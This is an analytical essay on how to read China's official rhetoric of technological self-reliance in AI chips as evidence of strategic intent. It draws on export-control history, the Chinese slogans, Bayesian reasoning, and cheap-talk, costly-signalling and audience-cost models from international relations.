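# Official Rhetoric of Technological Self-Reliance as Evidence of Strategic Intent in AI Competition

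## What do governments mean by technological self-reliance, and what intentions might lie behind it?

Technological self-reliance is the aim of being able to make or control critical technology without foreign suppliers who could cut it off. It matters in competition over artificial intelligence because the most capable AI systems run on chips that only a few companies can make, and governments have begun to decide which countries may buy those chips. Many governments now speak of self-reliance, but China's leaders are particularly insistent about it. Foreign analysts and officials treat Chinese leaders' statements as evidence of China's intentions.

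Specialists can read the same statement in very different ways. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, that China must "concentrate our efforts on mastering core technologies" such as high-end chips and basic software. The wording comes from a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the session, the researcher Kevin Neville read such language as "managing exposure to systemic risks" that every major country faces. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute saw a response to what Chinese leaders probably regard as an existential threat, and concluded that it was "game on for AI supremacy." Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought China meant to compete by using AI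 across its economy rather than by racing to build a machine with general human-level ability.

### Chips and export controls

An AI model consists of billions of numbers, and training or running it means multiplying them over and over. An AI chip is a processor that can do far more of these multiplications at once than an ordinary processor. Developers of large models use thousands of AI chips together.

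Few companies can make the best AI chips, because each stage of the work requires skills and machines that take decades to develop. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC needs machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Dutch firm ASML has a monopoly on these machines. Scientists in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have reportedly built one, using some parts from older ASML models. A point in the supply chain where buyers have no other supplier is called a chokepoint.

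An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale of listed goods and technology to certain buyers or countries, or requires a licence for it. In 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and the equipment that makes them, to China. It later widened the list, and allies imposed controls of their own. Borst explains in *The Economic Costs of China’s Self-Reliance Drive* that Washington also bars the use of American chipmaking tools and components in certain products anywhere in the world. A Chinese company may therefore be unable to get the chips even from a willing seller in a third country.

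### Three things self-reliance can mean

Complete self-reliance would be autarky, in which a country makes everything it needs and trades as little as possible. No country comes close to this in advanced chips. Ding (2023) points out in *Measuring China's Technological Self-Reliance Drive* that the United States, the leader in the field, had 11 percent of the world's chip manufacturing capacity in 2019 but bought 25 percent of the chips sold worldwide. Segal, in *China's Move to Greater Self Reliance*, calls complete self-reliance an unrealistic goal for China and expects Beijing to aim for a degree of it, on its own terms.

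A more modest aim is to keep trading but reduce dependence at chokepoints, by having a fallback wherever a foreign supplier could do serious harm. Xi set out this aim in an April 2020 speech to a Party economic commission, *Major Issues Concerning China’s Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development*, where he called for at least one alternative source for every important product and supply channel. Domestic production share, the most common measure of self-reliance, doesn't fit this aim well. China wanted to produce 70 percent of the chips it uses by 2025, but Ding notes that "domestic production" includes plants in China that belong to Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. Those companies have to follow foreign export rules, so their output is a poor fallback in a dispute with Washington.

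Governments may also want control over how technology works and how people use it, wherever it was made. China Brief's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future* describes a Chinese doctrine of "AI sovereignty", under which each nation has the right to regulate AI according to its own values and interests. A state could have much of this control while importing every chip, provided the seller could not switch the chips off or dictate their use. It could also make all its own chips and still depend on foreign software.

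Each of these aims involves a trade-off. *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice as a dilemma because countries work with one another to stay at the frontier of innovation, but these ties also expose them to coercion.

### The Chinese terms

The oldest of the Chinese slogans is *zili gengsheng*, roughly "revival through one's own efforts". The Communist Party adopted it in the 1930s, and it became a pillar of economic policy under Mao Zedong. *Mao Zedong’s Talk at the Beidaihe Central Committee Work Conference (Excerpt)* (1960) records Mao telling the Party, as Soviet help fell away, that China would have to rely on itself to acquire modern technology. Leaders still disagreed about how much to trade. *What will self-reliance mean for China?* (Batson, 2022) recounts that in the early 1960s Premier Zhou Enlai argued for exporting what China could make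 in order to buy what it could not, which he also called self-reliance. Mao's version prevailed and ended in near-isolation during the Cultural Revolution.

The usual official term today is *zili ziqiang*, "self-reliance and self-strengthening". China Media Project's *China Turns Up the Volume on Self-Reliance* (2021) dates the phrase "self-reliance and self-strengthening in science and technology" to a Party meeting in October 2020, which made it a "strategic support" for national development. The emphasis has moved from the whole economy to a set of critical technologies. Batson puts China's foreign trade at about 35 percent of GDP, against around 5 percent in the 1950s. With that much trade, China could not return to Mao's policy without wrecking its own industry.

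*Zizhu kekong*, translated as "independent and controllable" or "autonomously controllable", describes the kind of technology the leadership wants. Xi applied the term to AI hardware and software in April 2025. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* interprets it as independence from foreign suppliers and platforms. *Zizhu* is hard to translate because it can mean "independent", which suggests a country breaking away from others, or "indigenous", which suggests ordinary industrial upgrading at home. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) makes the case for each and concludes that a definitive answer may not be possible.

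Historians and analysts disagree about how much of this Xi revived. In Batson's account, Deng Xiaoping, who opened the economy after Mao, abandoned self-reliance entirely in the 1980s. MacroPolo's *Mao Redux* (2019) argues that every leader after Mao supported it, and *The Resilience of Self-reliance in China* (2026) traces the idea across nearly a century, always alongside some acceptance of foreign trade. The wording, at least, has stayed similar. The State Council, China's cabinet, wrote in a 2006 plan that "real core technologies cannot be bought", according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Key Core Technologies*. In August 2026, People's Daily's *Xi's commitment to the people* credited Xi with the view that China cannot get them by asking, buying or begging. Leaders with quite different policies have used this language, so it does not by itself reveal which policy a speaker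 has in mind.

### Intent, capability and resolve

Strategic intent is a government's main purpose in adopting a policy. Capability is what the government can do, and resolve is its willingness to make sacrifices to carry the policy through, whatever the purpose.

Evidence of a government's capability is often mistaken for evidence of its resolve, and vice versa. One measure of China's capability is that Chinese-made chips covered about 30 percent of domestic consumption in 2025, far short of the 70 percent target, according to CSIS. A government shows resolve through what it is willing to spend or give up. Borst cites an estimate that China spent nearly $250 billion on industrial policy in 2019, almost three times as much as the United States, and describes how state money kept flowing into chips despite corruption and costly failures. Trivium China's *It's the technology, stupid* (2023)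 concludes from a collection of Xi's remarks that he will tolerate a weaker economy so long as China gets better at innovation.

A government that fears a blockade might spend as much on self-reliance as a government that plans to impose one. Purpose is the hardest of the three to observe. *Translation Matters*, Johnston's study of how American officials read a speech by Xi, says that inferring another state's intentions is rarely easy, even with plenty of information. A determined speech is therefore not enough to show that the speaker is aggressive.

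### Six readings

Self-reliance talk may serve at least six purposes.

A government that wants self-reliance as insurance fears that a foreign power will stop selling to it. It will accept inferior domestic chips as a reserve while it continues to import better ones. Borst traces Beijing's fear to the Korean War embargo, the withdrawal of Soviet advisers and the sanctions that followed the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Denis Simon, a scholar of Chinese business, wrote in East Asia Forum in 2021 that China's emphasis on self-reliance was "not by choice" and that its leaders felt the United States had backed them into a corner.

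A government may also seek self-reliance to prepare for conflict. It wants an economy and armed forces that can keep working through a war, or through the sanctions it expects its own actions to provoke. It cares less about price than about stockpiles, military supply and being ready by a certain date, and a promise of normal peacetime trade would not satisfy it. Such preparation can be defensive, as when Mao's government moved key industries inland because it feared an American or Soviet attack.

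Where the purpose is industrial development, the government wants its companies to do more valuable work and earn more from it. It welcomes foreign investors who bring skills, and it judges success by productivity and exports. DigiChina associates this sense of "indigenous innovation" with Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor. Practice under Hu was consistent with this. Ding cites research showing that foreign-invested companies produced over half the exports of China's high-tech zones in 2009.

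A government that seeks dominance wants others to depend on it, so it would keep pushing even after it had caught up and secured its own supplies. Xi said in July 2026 that China was moving from participant to "pioneer and leader" in science and technology, according to Beijing Review's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026). Liang (2026) covered the same speech under the more combative headline *Xi calls for innovation system overhaul to beat China’s global tech rivals*, and also reported Xi's complaints about weak original research and wasteful spending. Wanting to lead is weak evidence of seeking dominance, since a country can want the best laboratories without wanting power over anyone else.

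A government may instead be playing up its independence to win a concession, such as looser export controls, by persuading the other side that it will gain less from withholding supplies. Such a government has a reason to exaggerate its progress and would slow the programme down for a good enough offer. China Brief finds an element of this in Xi's position that cooperation with the United States on AI depends on Western AI technology flowing into China.

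The last purpose is domestic politics, where the speaker wants obedience from officials, patience from the public, or someone foreign to blame. ORCA's *Institutionalisation of Self-Reliance in China's Tech Strategy* describes a narrative that turns outside pressure into a mandate at home. Lingua Sinica observed that after the April 2025 session, provincial leaders hurried to declare their agreement with Xi. Companies also use the slogans. DigiChina found "indigenous innovation" attached to a ten-year warranty on consumer electronics.

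### Asking for the main purpose

A single passage can express several of these purposes. In the April 2020 speech, Xi said China should build domestic supply in areas vital to national security, so that the economy would still run "in extreme situations". This would serve as insurance, and possibly as preparation for war. He also said China should strengthen the industries in which it already leads and tighten the world's dependence on them, to deter foreigners from cutting China off. His stated aim was defensive, but this method also gives China power over other countries.

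Two English translations change the meaning of the passage. The CSIS translation has Xi seeking a deterrent "based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners", but in the Chinese, the foreigners are the ones cutting off supply. The official English edition, Xi's *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development* (2021), is accurate about the deterrent but softens "dependence on China" into China's deeper "involvement" in global industry.

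Most large programmes serve several purposes, so it is more useful to ask which one decides what the government does when they conflict. If Washington offered China a permanent guarantee of advanced chips, a government that mainly wanted a concession would accept and ease off its push for self-reliance, while one seeking dominance would take the chips and carry on. A government that wants insurance is harder to distinguish by this test, because it may distrust the guarantee and carry on too.

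Sanctions-proofing, the work of making an economy able to withstand foreign restrictions, raises the same problem more acutely. One government might fear an unprovoked cut-off, while another plans to blockade a neighbour and expects sanctions in return. Both could stockpile chips, pay for new factories and order state companies to replace foreign parts, and both could truthfully say that they are protecting themselves against foreign pressure. Intentions can also change after the work is done, because a country that sanctions no longer hurt can coerce others with less to lose, even if its leaders set out only to defend themselves. To tell the two governments apart, an outsider would have to look beyond the chip programme, for instance at military preparations near the neighbour or at deadlines that make sense only if a conflict is coming.

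## When does a public statement tell an outsider anything about intent?

A statement is evidence of an intention if a government with that intention is more likely to make it than a government without it. If governments with different aims would all give the same speech, it does little to distinguish them, even if the speaker is sincere. Bayes' rule shows how much the speech should change a listener's beliefs, and game theory helps explain why some statements are easy to imitate and others are not.

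### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. If an analyst gives one explanation a 30 percent chance of being right and the only alternative 70 percent, the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 leaves the analyst's belief unchanged.

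Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the government seeks dominance and a 70 percent chance that it seeks insurance, leaving other purposes aside. A leader then calls for self-reliance in chips. The probability of such a speech is 0.98 if the government seeks dominance and 0.95 if it seeks insurance. These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are illustrative. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 divided by 0.95, or about 1.03, so the odds of dominance rise from 0.43 to 0.44, and its probability rises from 30 percent to about 31 percent.

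A missing speech would have been stronger evidence than the speech was. On the same numbers, a government seeking dominance would skip the speech 2 percent of the time and one seeking insurance would skip it 5 percent of the time, so a missing speech would lower the analyst's estimate of the probability that the government seeks dominance to about 15 percent. But the analyst could expect the speech to be missing only about one time in 25.

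More specific statements can be stronger evidence of intent. Suppose the probability that a leader says the country should be able to cut its rivals off from chips is 0.30 if the goal is dominance and 0.05 if it is insurance. The ratio of 6 would raise an outsider's estimate of the probability of dominance from 30 to 72 percent. Xi's call in April 2020 to tighten the world's dependence on Chinese industry is somewhat similar. But he presented it as a deterrent, and a government that feared a cut-off might well say the same, so the ratio for his statement is probably a good deal lower.

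The ratio also depends on which purposes the analyst is comparing. A government worried about its security is more likely than one that only wants better industries to talk of "extreme situations", as Xi did in the same speech. The remark is much less useful for distinguishing insurance from preparation for war.

### Why talk is cheap

An analyst estimating these probabilities has to ask what each kind of government would want its listeners to do. This matters most for cheap talk, statements that are as easy for the speaker to make when they are false as when they are true.

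Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models how much a listener can learn from cheap talk. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver understands the sender's interests and allows for them when interpreting the message.

Suppose only a country's government knows how well the country could manage without foreign chips, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly well), and every value is equally likely at the start. A rival wants an accurate estimate. The government wants the rival to overestimate by 0.1, so that an export ban looks less worthwhile, and so it can't credibly report an exact figure. If the rival believed such reports, a government whose true figure was 0.3 would report 0.4. The rival would realise this and stop believing them.

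A vague report can still be credible. With these numbers, the government can honestly report only whether it is below or above 0.3. If the rival hears "below", its best estimate is 0.15, the middle of that range, and if it hears "above", its best estimate is 0.65. A government at 0.2 would like the rival to think 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, it truthfully reports "below".

How much the rival can learn from a statement depends on how far apart the two sides' interests are. If the government wanted an overestimate of only 0.05, it could credibly distinguish three ranges, but if it wanted 0.25 or more, the rival would learn nothing. These results follow from a formula in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), notes for an MIT course. More generally, Crawford and Sobel proved that, under certain assumptions, talk can carry more information when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

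Wolitzky also describes the extreme case in which the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. In the simplest version, the receiver can't learn anything. Statements about the purpose of self-reliance come close to this case. A government that wants self-reliance as insurance would like foreigners to keep selling it chips and not to form an alliance against it. So would a government that wants dominance, at least until it has caught up. Both have reason to call their programmes defensive, so a foreign listener can't tell from their words which one is honest.

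### What talk can still reveal

Talk can nevertheless help people to coordinate, and it can reveal a speaker's priorities. Both are good reasons not to ignore official speeches.

A speaker and an audience coordinate most easily when they want the same thing. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) describes a simple game in which one player sees how a coin has landed and sends a message to another, who guesses the result. If both gain from a correct guess, they will eventually settle on a shared code, even if the messages meant nothing at first. Political slogans may work in a similar way. If Beijing wants provincial officials to pay for chipmaking tools before aircraft engines, it gains little by misleading them about that preference, and a foreigner who overhears the instruction learns the preference too. But the interests of Beijing and the provinces overlap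 only partly, and a province may repeat the slogan mainly to get a subsidy.

A statement of priorities can be credible even when the speaker and listener have different interests. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and wants a customer to buy either one. Praising both is useless, because any seller would do it. But the customer can believe the seller about which is better, since the seller earns the same from either sale. This comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Wolitzky warns that the result may be fragile, because a seller with even a slight preference for selling one product might recommend it whether or not it is better.

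Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2010) models crises in which states bargain over two issues at once. In the model, messages that a state loses nothing by sending can still greatly change what the other side believes about the sender's resolve. Governments arguing about technology usually have several issues to bargain over. If a government presses hard for chipmaking machines and says little about finished chips, a negotiator may learn which it needs more.

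Statements can also have consequences that the speaker doesn't control, because a state that believes another is hostile may arm itself, look for allies or strike first. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, includes these responses in a model of crisis bargaining and finds that an adversary's cheap talk can then affect what others think it intends. He also finds that a determined state may keep its intentions to itself even when revealing them would prevent a war. An open threat to use technology against other countries would deserve attention because it invites them to respond. Mild language is weaker evidence of mild intentions, since a hostile government has good reason to use it.

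Speeches can show which technologies a government wants most, but they reveal less about why. A government that fears a blockade would put chips near the top of its list, and so would one that hopes to control the world's supply.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

Analysts can look for evidence that a deceiver would struggle to produce. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis*, a profile from 2000, that an actor can send signals with little effort, while an index is behaviour that is too difficult to fake or too closely tied to what the actor is.

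A speech promoting self-reliance would be a signal in Jervis's sense. An index might be which chips engineers at state companies buy when they think nobody is watching. If they keep choosing foreign chips, the official enthusiasm for domestic ones probably exceeds the confidence in them. Indices can mislead too, because a government that knows what observers are measuring can try to manipulate it. For instance, it could raise the share of chips produced domestically by inviting foreign companies to build plants in the country.

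Later writers focused on cost, and many now use "signal" for both costly and cheap acts. A costly act is informative when it is worthwhile for one kind of government but not for another. Suppose a set of chip plants costs 100. A government determined to become independent values the plants at 80, while one bluffing to win concessions values them at 10. Each would gain 50 from convincing foreigners that it is determined. The determined government would come out 30 ahead by building (80 plus 50, minus 100), but the bluffer would lose 40, so only the determined government builds and foreigners can tell the two apart.

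Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways in which leaders can make their statements costly. They can sink costs by doing something costly at once, such as mobilising troops, which they cannot recover whatever happens next. They can also tie their hands by making a commitment that harms them only if they back down, usually because people at home would punish a retreat.

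### Four kinds of costly signal

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types differ in two respects. One is whether the cost comes now or later, and the other is whether it depends on what the signaller does next. Combining these gives four types:

| | Cost is fixed | Cost depends on later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
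| **Paid later** | Installment costs | Tying hands |

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four types to AI. For example, public commitments to test AI models tie hands, while accounting tools that track the chips in data centres carry installment costs. Most of the paper's examples concern governments and companies that want to reassure others, but the scheme also fits a self-reliance policy.

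A government makes it harder to back down when it announces a target it would be embarrassed to miss, or when it bans foreign chips from public offices and makes the ban awkward to lift. China's target for domestic chip production, which it missed, looks like such a commitment, but it could bind the leadership only to the extent that someone could punish them for failing. This domestic penalty for backing down, known as an audience cost, is hard for foreigners to observe.

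Money already spent on laboratories and failed chip companies is a sunk cost, as is the value of working foreign computers that a ministry throws away. These costs suggest that the government is serious about self-reliance, particularly if it could have bought better chips abroad for less.

A government takes on installment costs when it commits itself to years of further expense, for instance by requiring state companies to buy domestic chips that are slower or more expensive than foreign ones. Quek contrasts building a nuclear base abroad, which is a sunk cost, with running it, which is an installment cost. He notes that a government may be able to stop paying later. A ten-year purchasing plan is therefore more convincing if it would be hard to cancel, and analysts can learn more by checking whether the government pays each year.

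Reducible costs are also paid at the start, but the signaller can recover some of the value by carrying out its threat. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters, which are expensive but make a war less damaging if the state decides to fight. He recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received a report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties shortly before Khrushchev proposed a settlement in the Cuban Missile Crisis. A stockpile of foreign chips is similar because it ties up money in goods that lose value quickly but is useful if supplies stop. Like other sanctions-proofing, it makes a threat to endure sanctions more believable whether or not the government means to provoke them.

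To test whether such costs persuade people, Quek ran experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read about a country threatening to go to war over territory and judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. Quek varied the type of cost and set its size at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a high cost was more convincing than no cost, but a low cost was not. Reducible costs made the threat more credible even when they were low. The experiments suggest that modest sacrifices may go unnoticed, but they are weak evidence of how a foreign ministry reacts to chip subsidies, because the participants were ordinary Americans judging imaginary countries.

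Real policies rarely fit one type exactly. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilising an army both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs money and makes victory more likely if war comes. In his model, unlike models with only one kind of cost, a state can sometimes bluff successfully. A chip plant also fits more than one type, because the government has paid for it, local officials and workers will resist its closure, and it makes the country less vulnerable to export controls.

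Observers can also see signals where there are none. CSET warns that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may think about their costs differently from governments. A Chinese company might switch to domestic chips because they are cheap enough and available, and a foreign analyst might mistake this for evidence of a national plan.

### Why reassurance is harder

Most of this theory concerns a state that wants others to believe it is determined. A state that wants to seem harmless faces a different problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examined a difficult hypothetical case in which the United States might develop AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of other countries. They thought such AI might not be technically possible, but fear of it could still tempt rivals to attack first. The United States would then want to convince those rivals that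 it would not abuse its power.

In their model, a state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The state can send a costly signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack while it still can. If the rival doesn't attack, the state gains an overwhelming advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Sunk costs don't help an outsider tell a restrained state from an aggressive one. Suppose either state would lose 10 in a war, and an aggressive state would gain 50 by exploiting its advantage. A restrained state will spend up to 10 on a signal that prevents an attack, because the signal saves it that loss. An aggressive state will spend up to 60, because the same signal also lets it gain the 50. It will therefore match any amount the restrained state is willing to spend. Patell and Guest show that installment costs fail for much the same reason.

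Tied hands can keep a rival safe without revealing which kind of state it faces. If the penalty for breaking the promise is more than 50, neither kind will break it. But it is hard to make the penalty large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might have little influence over a country with overwhelming power. The penalty has to remain large enough after the state has become much stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem.

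In the type shift problem, a restrained state may become aggressive later. Suppose its rival would lose 10 by attacking now and 100 by being exploited later. The rival will attack whenever it thinks the chance of such a change is above 10 percent. Even an honest promise of restraint may not reassure the rival, because the leaders who made it may lose power or change their minds.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme cases. If rivals doubt that the United States will ever have such an advantage, or that it would want to abuse it, modest reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack. They treat diplomatic statements as noisy evidence of intentions that still has some value. Officials who emphasise the same peaceful aims for years may make a benign explanation more believable. They still regard talk as a complement to measures that demand greater sacrifice.

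A self-reliance programme creates a milder version of the same problem. A government that wants dominance would like others to see its programme as defensive at least as much as one that only wants insurance would. Outsiders can't tell which aim a government has from its increased spending on domestic chips. The type shift problem also applies, because a chip industry can outlast the leaders who built it and their reasons for building it.

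One of Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals is for the United States to place something valuable with a third party, to be forfeited if the United States broke its promise. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. Dependence on foreign suppliers has a similar effect, though nobody designed it for that purpose. A country that needs foreign chips stands to lose them if it attacks someone. Becoming self-reliant removes that risk, whatever the country's leaders intend.

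### What a costly programme leaves open

The chip plants that cost 100 were enough to separate a determined government from a bluffer. Now suppose two governments are determined. One values the plants at 80 because it fears a cut-off, and the other values them at 85 because it wants to control the world's supply. Both will build, so the expense shows that a government is determined to become self-reliant, but not why.

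This can mislead an analyst who is paying attention to only one explanation. Suppose the analyst starts by giving insurance 40 percent, dominance 30 percent and bargaining 30 percent. A government seeking insurance or dominance would build the plants with a probability of 0.9, and a government that was only bargaining would do so with a probability of 0.2. If the plants are built, bargaining falls to about 9 percent, insurance rises to 52 percent and dominance rises to 39 percent. Insurance and dominance rise only because bargaining has become less likely, and the odds between them are still 4 to 3. An analyst who looked only at the rise in dominance might conclude that the plants are evidence of a plan to dominate.

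To learn about a government's purpose, an analyst needs an act that would set back one possible purpose more than another. Helping other countries develop their own suppliers might be such an act. A government that wants insurance would lose some sales but keep its protection, whereas a government that wants dominance would weaken the dependence it was trying to create.

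## Who are self-reliance statements addressed to?

Different audiences learn different things from a speech about self-reliance. Officials may take it as an order, while a chip company sees a chance of more sales and a foreign government sees a warning. Some of these audiences can also punish a leader who breaks a promise, which affects how seriously outsiders should take the promise.

### Officials and provinces

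Beijing relies on provinces, ministries and state companies to carry out its policies, and leaders use speeches to tell them what to work on. Such instructions are evidence about policy even if the leader had no foreign audience in mind.

At the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi called for AI hardware and software that China controls itself. Leaders in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong quickly held special meetings to carry out his instructions, according to Lingua Sinica. Zhejiang's Party secretary, Wang Hao, promised to "build a new computing power system and accelerate AI+ initiatives", referring to the policy of applying AI throughout the economy. Such a public declaration of agreement is called *biaotai*, roughly "stating one's position".

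Xi asked for independence from foreign suppliers, but a province could keep Wang's promise to build computing centres and find new uses for AI with foreign chips. Declarations are also weak evidence that a province will do much. An official who stayed silent would stand out, so reluctant officials have as much reason to speak up as keen ones. Budgets and purchasing orders would be better evidence of a province's effort.

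An instruction to officials can be good evidence that a policy is coming. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that Beijing will start a large new programme for AI chips, and Xi then tells officials to concentrate on these chips. If the probability of that instruction is 0.9 when a programme is coming and 0.3 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the analyst should raise the estimate to 75 percent. But like other speeches, the instruction does little to show whether Beijing is seeking insurance or dominance.

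### Companies and investors

Companies want to know whether anyone will buy what they make. Suppose a factory for domestic AI chips costs 100. It will earn 180 if the state keeps favouring domestic chips for a decade, and 40 if the state withdraws its support. The factory is worth building only if the chance of lasting support is above about 43 percent, so a speech by Xi that raises an investor's estimate from 40 to 50 percent would lead the investor to build it.

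The government therefore has a reason to sound more committed than it is. Experienced investors will allow for this, and many will wait for a subsidy or a purchase contract before investing. If Beijing encourages them to build and then lets state companies go back to foreign chips, investors will be slower to believe it next time.

Foreign companies also follow these statements. A chip exporter may conclude that its Chinese customers will eventually stop buying from it, and press its own government to let it sell to them in the meantime.

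### The public

The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told a congressional committee that tariffs and other foreign penalties could give Chinese leaders "a ready excuse for poor performance at home" (*Testimony by Jessica Chen Weiss, Cornell University*, 2019).

Many Chinese people seem to favour a hard line. *Public opinion in China is hardening on America and Taiwan* describes a poll in which 62 percent backed retaliation in the trade war even if it was costly to China, for instance by cutting off exports of rare earths. Only 4 percent supported negotiating over export controls on chips. The article attributes the agreement among respondents partly to consistent messages from the state, so the leadership may face public pressure that it helped to create.

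Polls in China may also overstate agreement with the government. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports that over 90 percent of respondents supported the Communist Party when researchers asked them directly. The researchers also used list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. One group's list includes an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts is the share who agree with it. Averages of 2.1 and 2.7, for example, would mean 60 percent agree. Measured this way, support for the Party was between 50 and 70 percent. Chips are a less sensitive subject than the Party, but some people may still give the answer they think officials want.

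### Rival governments

Foreign governments study what Chinese leaders tell their own officials, and the leaders know it. In April 2020, Xi gave a speech to the Party's economic commission, which the Party later published. The commission's members had already heard the speech, so publishing it mainly served other audiences. These may have included the foreigners Xi wanted to deter from cutting off supplies to China.

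A statement can serve domestic and foreign purposes at once. Chubb and Wang (2023), in *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs*, criticise foreign policy analysts for treating complementary explanations of Chinese propaganda as competing ones. So even if a speech was useful at home, Beijing may also have meant it as a warning.

Rivals may believe the warning and still not respond as Beijing would like. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, Andrew Chubb asked experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and six Indo-Pacific countries about an imaginary crisis with China. While the two sides dealt with it privately, the American experts were the most confident that China would back down. When Chubb added Chinese public opinion to the scenario, the American, British and Australian experts were more likely than the others to raise their estimates of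 China's resolve. But China's publicity more often pushed experts towards standing firm than towards compromise.

Ordinary people may interpret the same publicity differently. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* reports a survey experiment in 11 countries in which many respondents thought China was less willing to use force after it publicised a crisis. If US policymakers react to self-reliance speeches as Chubb's experts did, the speeches could persuade them that China is serious and make them keener to tighten export controls.

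### Third countries

Xi had a different audience on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The guests included the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. Xi said AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation" and not one country's solo performance, according to the Associated Press's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). He promised developing countries 5,000 training opportunities in AI over five years, and offered 30 countries access to a Chinese AI early-warning system for weather. The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement with China to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

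This offer doesn't contradict what Xi says at home if self-reliance means only that China should not depend on foreign suppliers. China can reduce its dependence and still sell or give technology to others, and sales abroad would help pay for its chips and models. In Shanghai, Xi also repeated a longstanding complaint that some countries are "overstretching" the concept of national security. Objecting to foreign restrictions is consistent with preparing for more of them.

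The two messages are harder to reconcile on whether dependence is safe. If China takes a risk by relying on American chips, Kazakhstan might reasonably worry about relying on Chinese AI. How much it should worry depends on the kind of help it gets. A country that downloads an open model, such as one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, keeps a working copy whatever Beijing does later. But it could lose access overnight to a service that runs on computers in China.

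Training fits a goal of dominance less well than the rest of the offer does, because people who can build AI systems themselves need less from China. But 5,000 places over five years is only 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, and engineers who learn on Chinese products may keep buying them. A government seeking dominance could therefore make this offer with little risk to that goal.

### The cost of backing down

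Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) introduced the idea of audience costs. In its model of a crisis, two leaders decide at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation continues.

Suppose a leader would lose 15 by going to war and 10 by giving way at the start, and so would rather give way. If weeks of public threats add an audience cost of 8, giving way would mean losing 18, and the leader would rather fight. A leader who wants to avoid war therefore has to settle before the audience cost reaches 5. Above 5, the leader is willing to fight, and a rival who knows roughly how large the losses are can see this.

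Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states, because democratic leaders face stronger domestic audiences. If so, a promise by Xi would bind him less than the same promise would bind an elected president.

Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, replied that most authoritarian leaders also have an audience, the senior officials and officers who keep them in power. This audience makes threats credible only if its members can act together to punish the leader, they think backing down after a threat is worse than never having made one, and foreigners can see that punishment is possible.

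The first condition is difficult to meet because nobody wants to join a plot that fails, so officials will act against a leader only if they can safely find out whether enough others will join them. Weeks gives the example of Khrushchev, whose colleagues removed him in 1964. He did not control the secret police, so the plotters could win its support without his finding out. Nearly all the top officials kept their positions afterwards. Stalin, by contrast, could use the secret police against his colleagues. In Weeks's study of military disputes, democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies, but they did have one over some, including "personalist" regimes, in which one person can prevent the elite from organising.

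China's ruling party has collective bodies, but Weiss's testimony describes Xi's rule as increasingly personal. The more control Xi has over the security services and promotions, the less his colleagues can do to hold him to his word. Foreigners would also struggle to see a threat to his position, because the Party's leaders settle their disputes in secret.

Protests are easier to observe. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss, 2013) argues that foreigners can learn about an authoritarian government's resolve from whether it allows or stifles nationalist protests. Because these protests are risky for the government and hard to repress, allowing them suggests that it is determined, while stopping them suggests that it wants to keep room for compromise.

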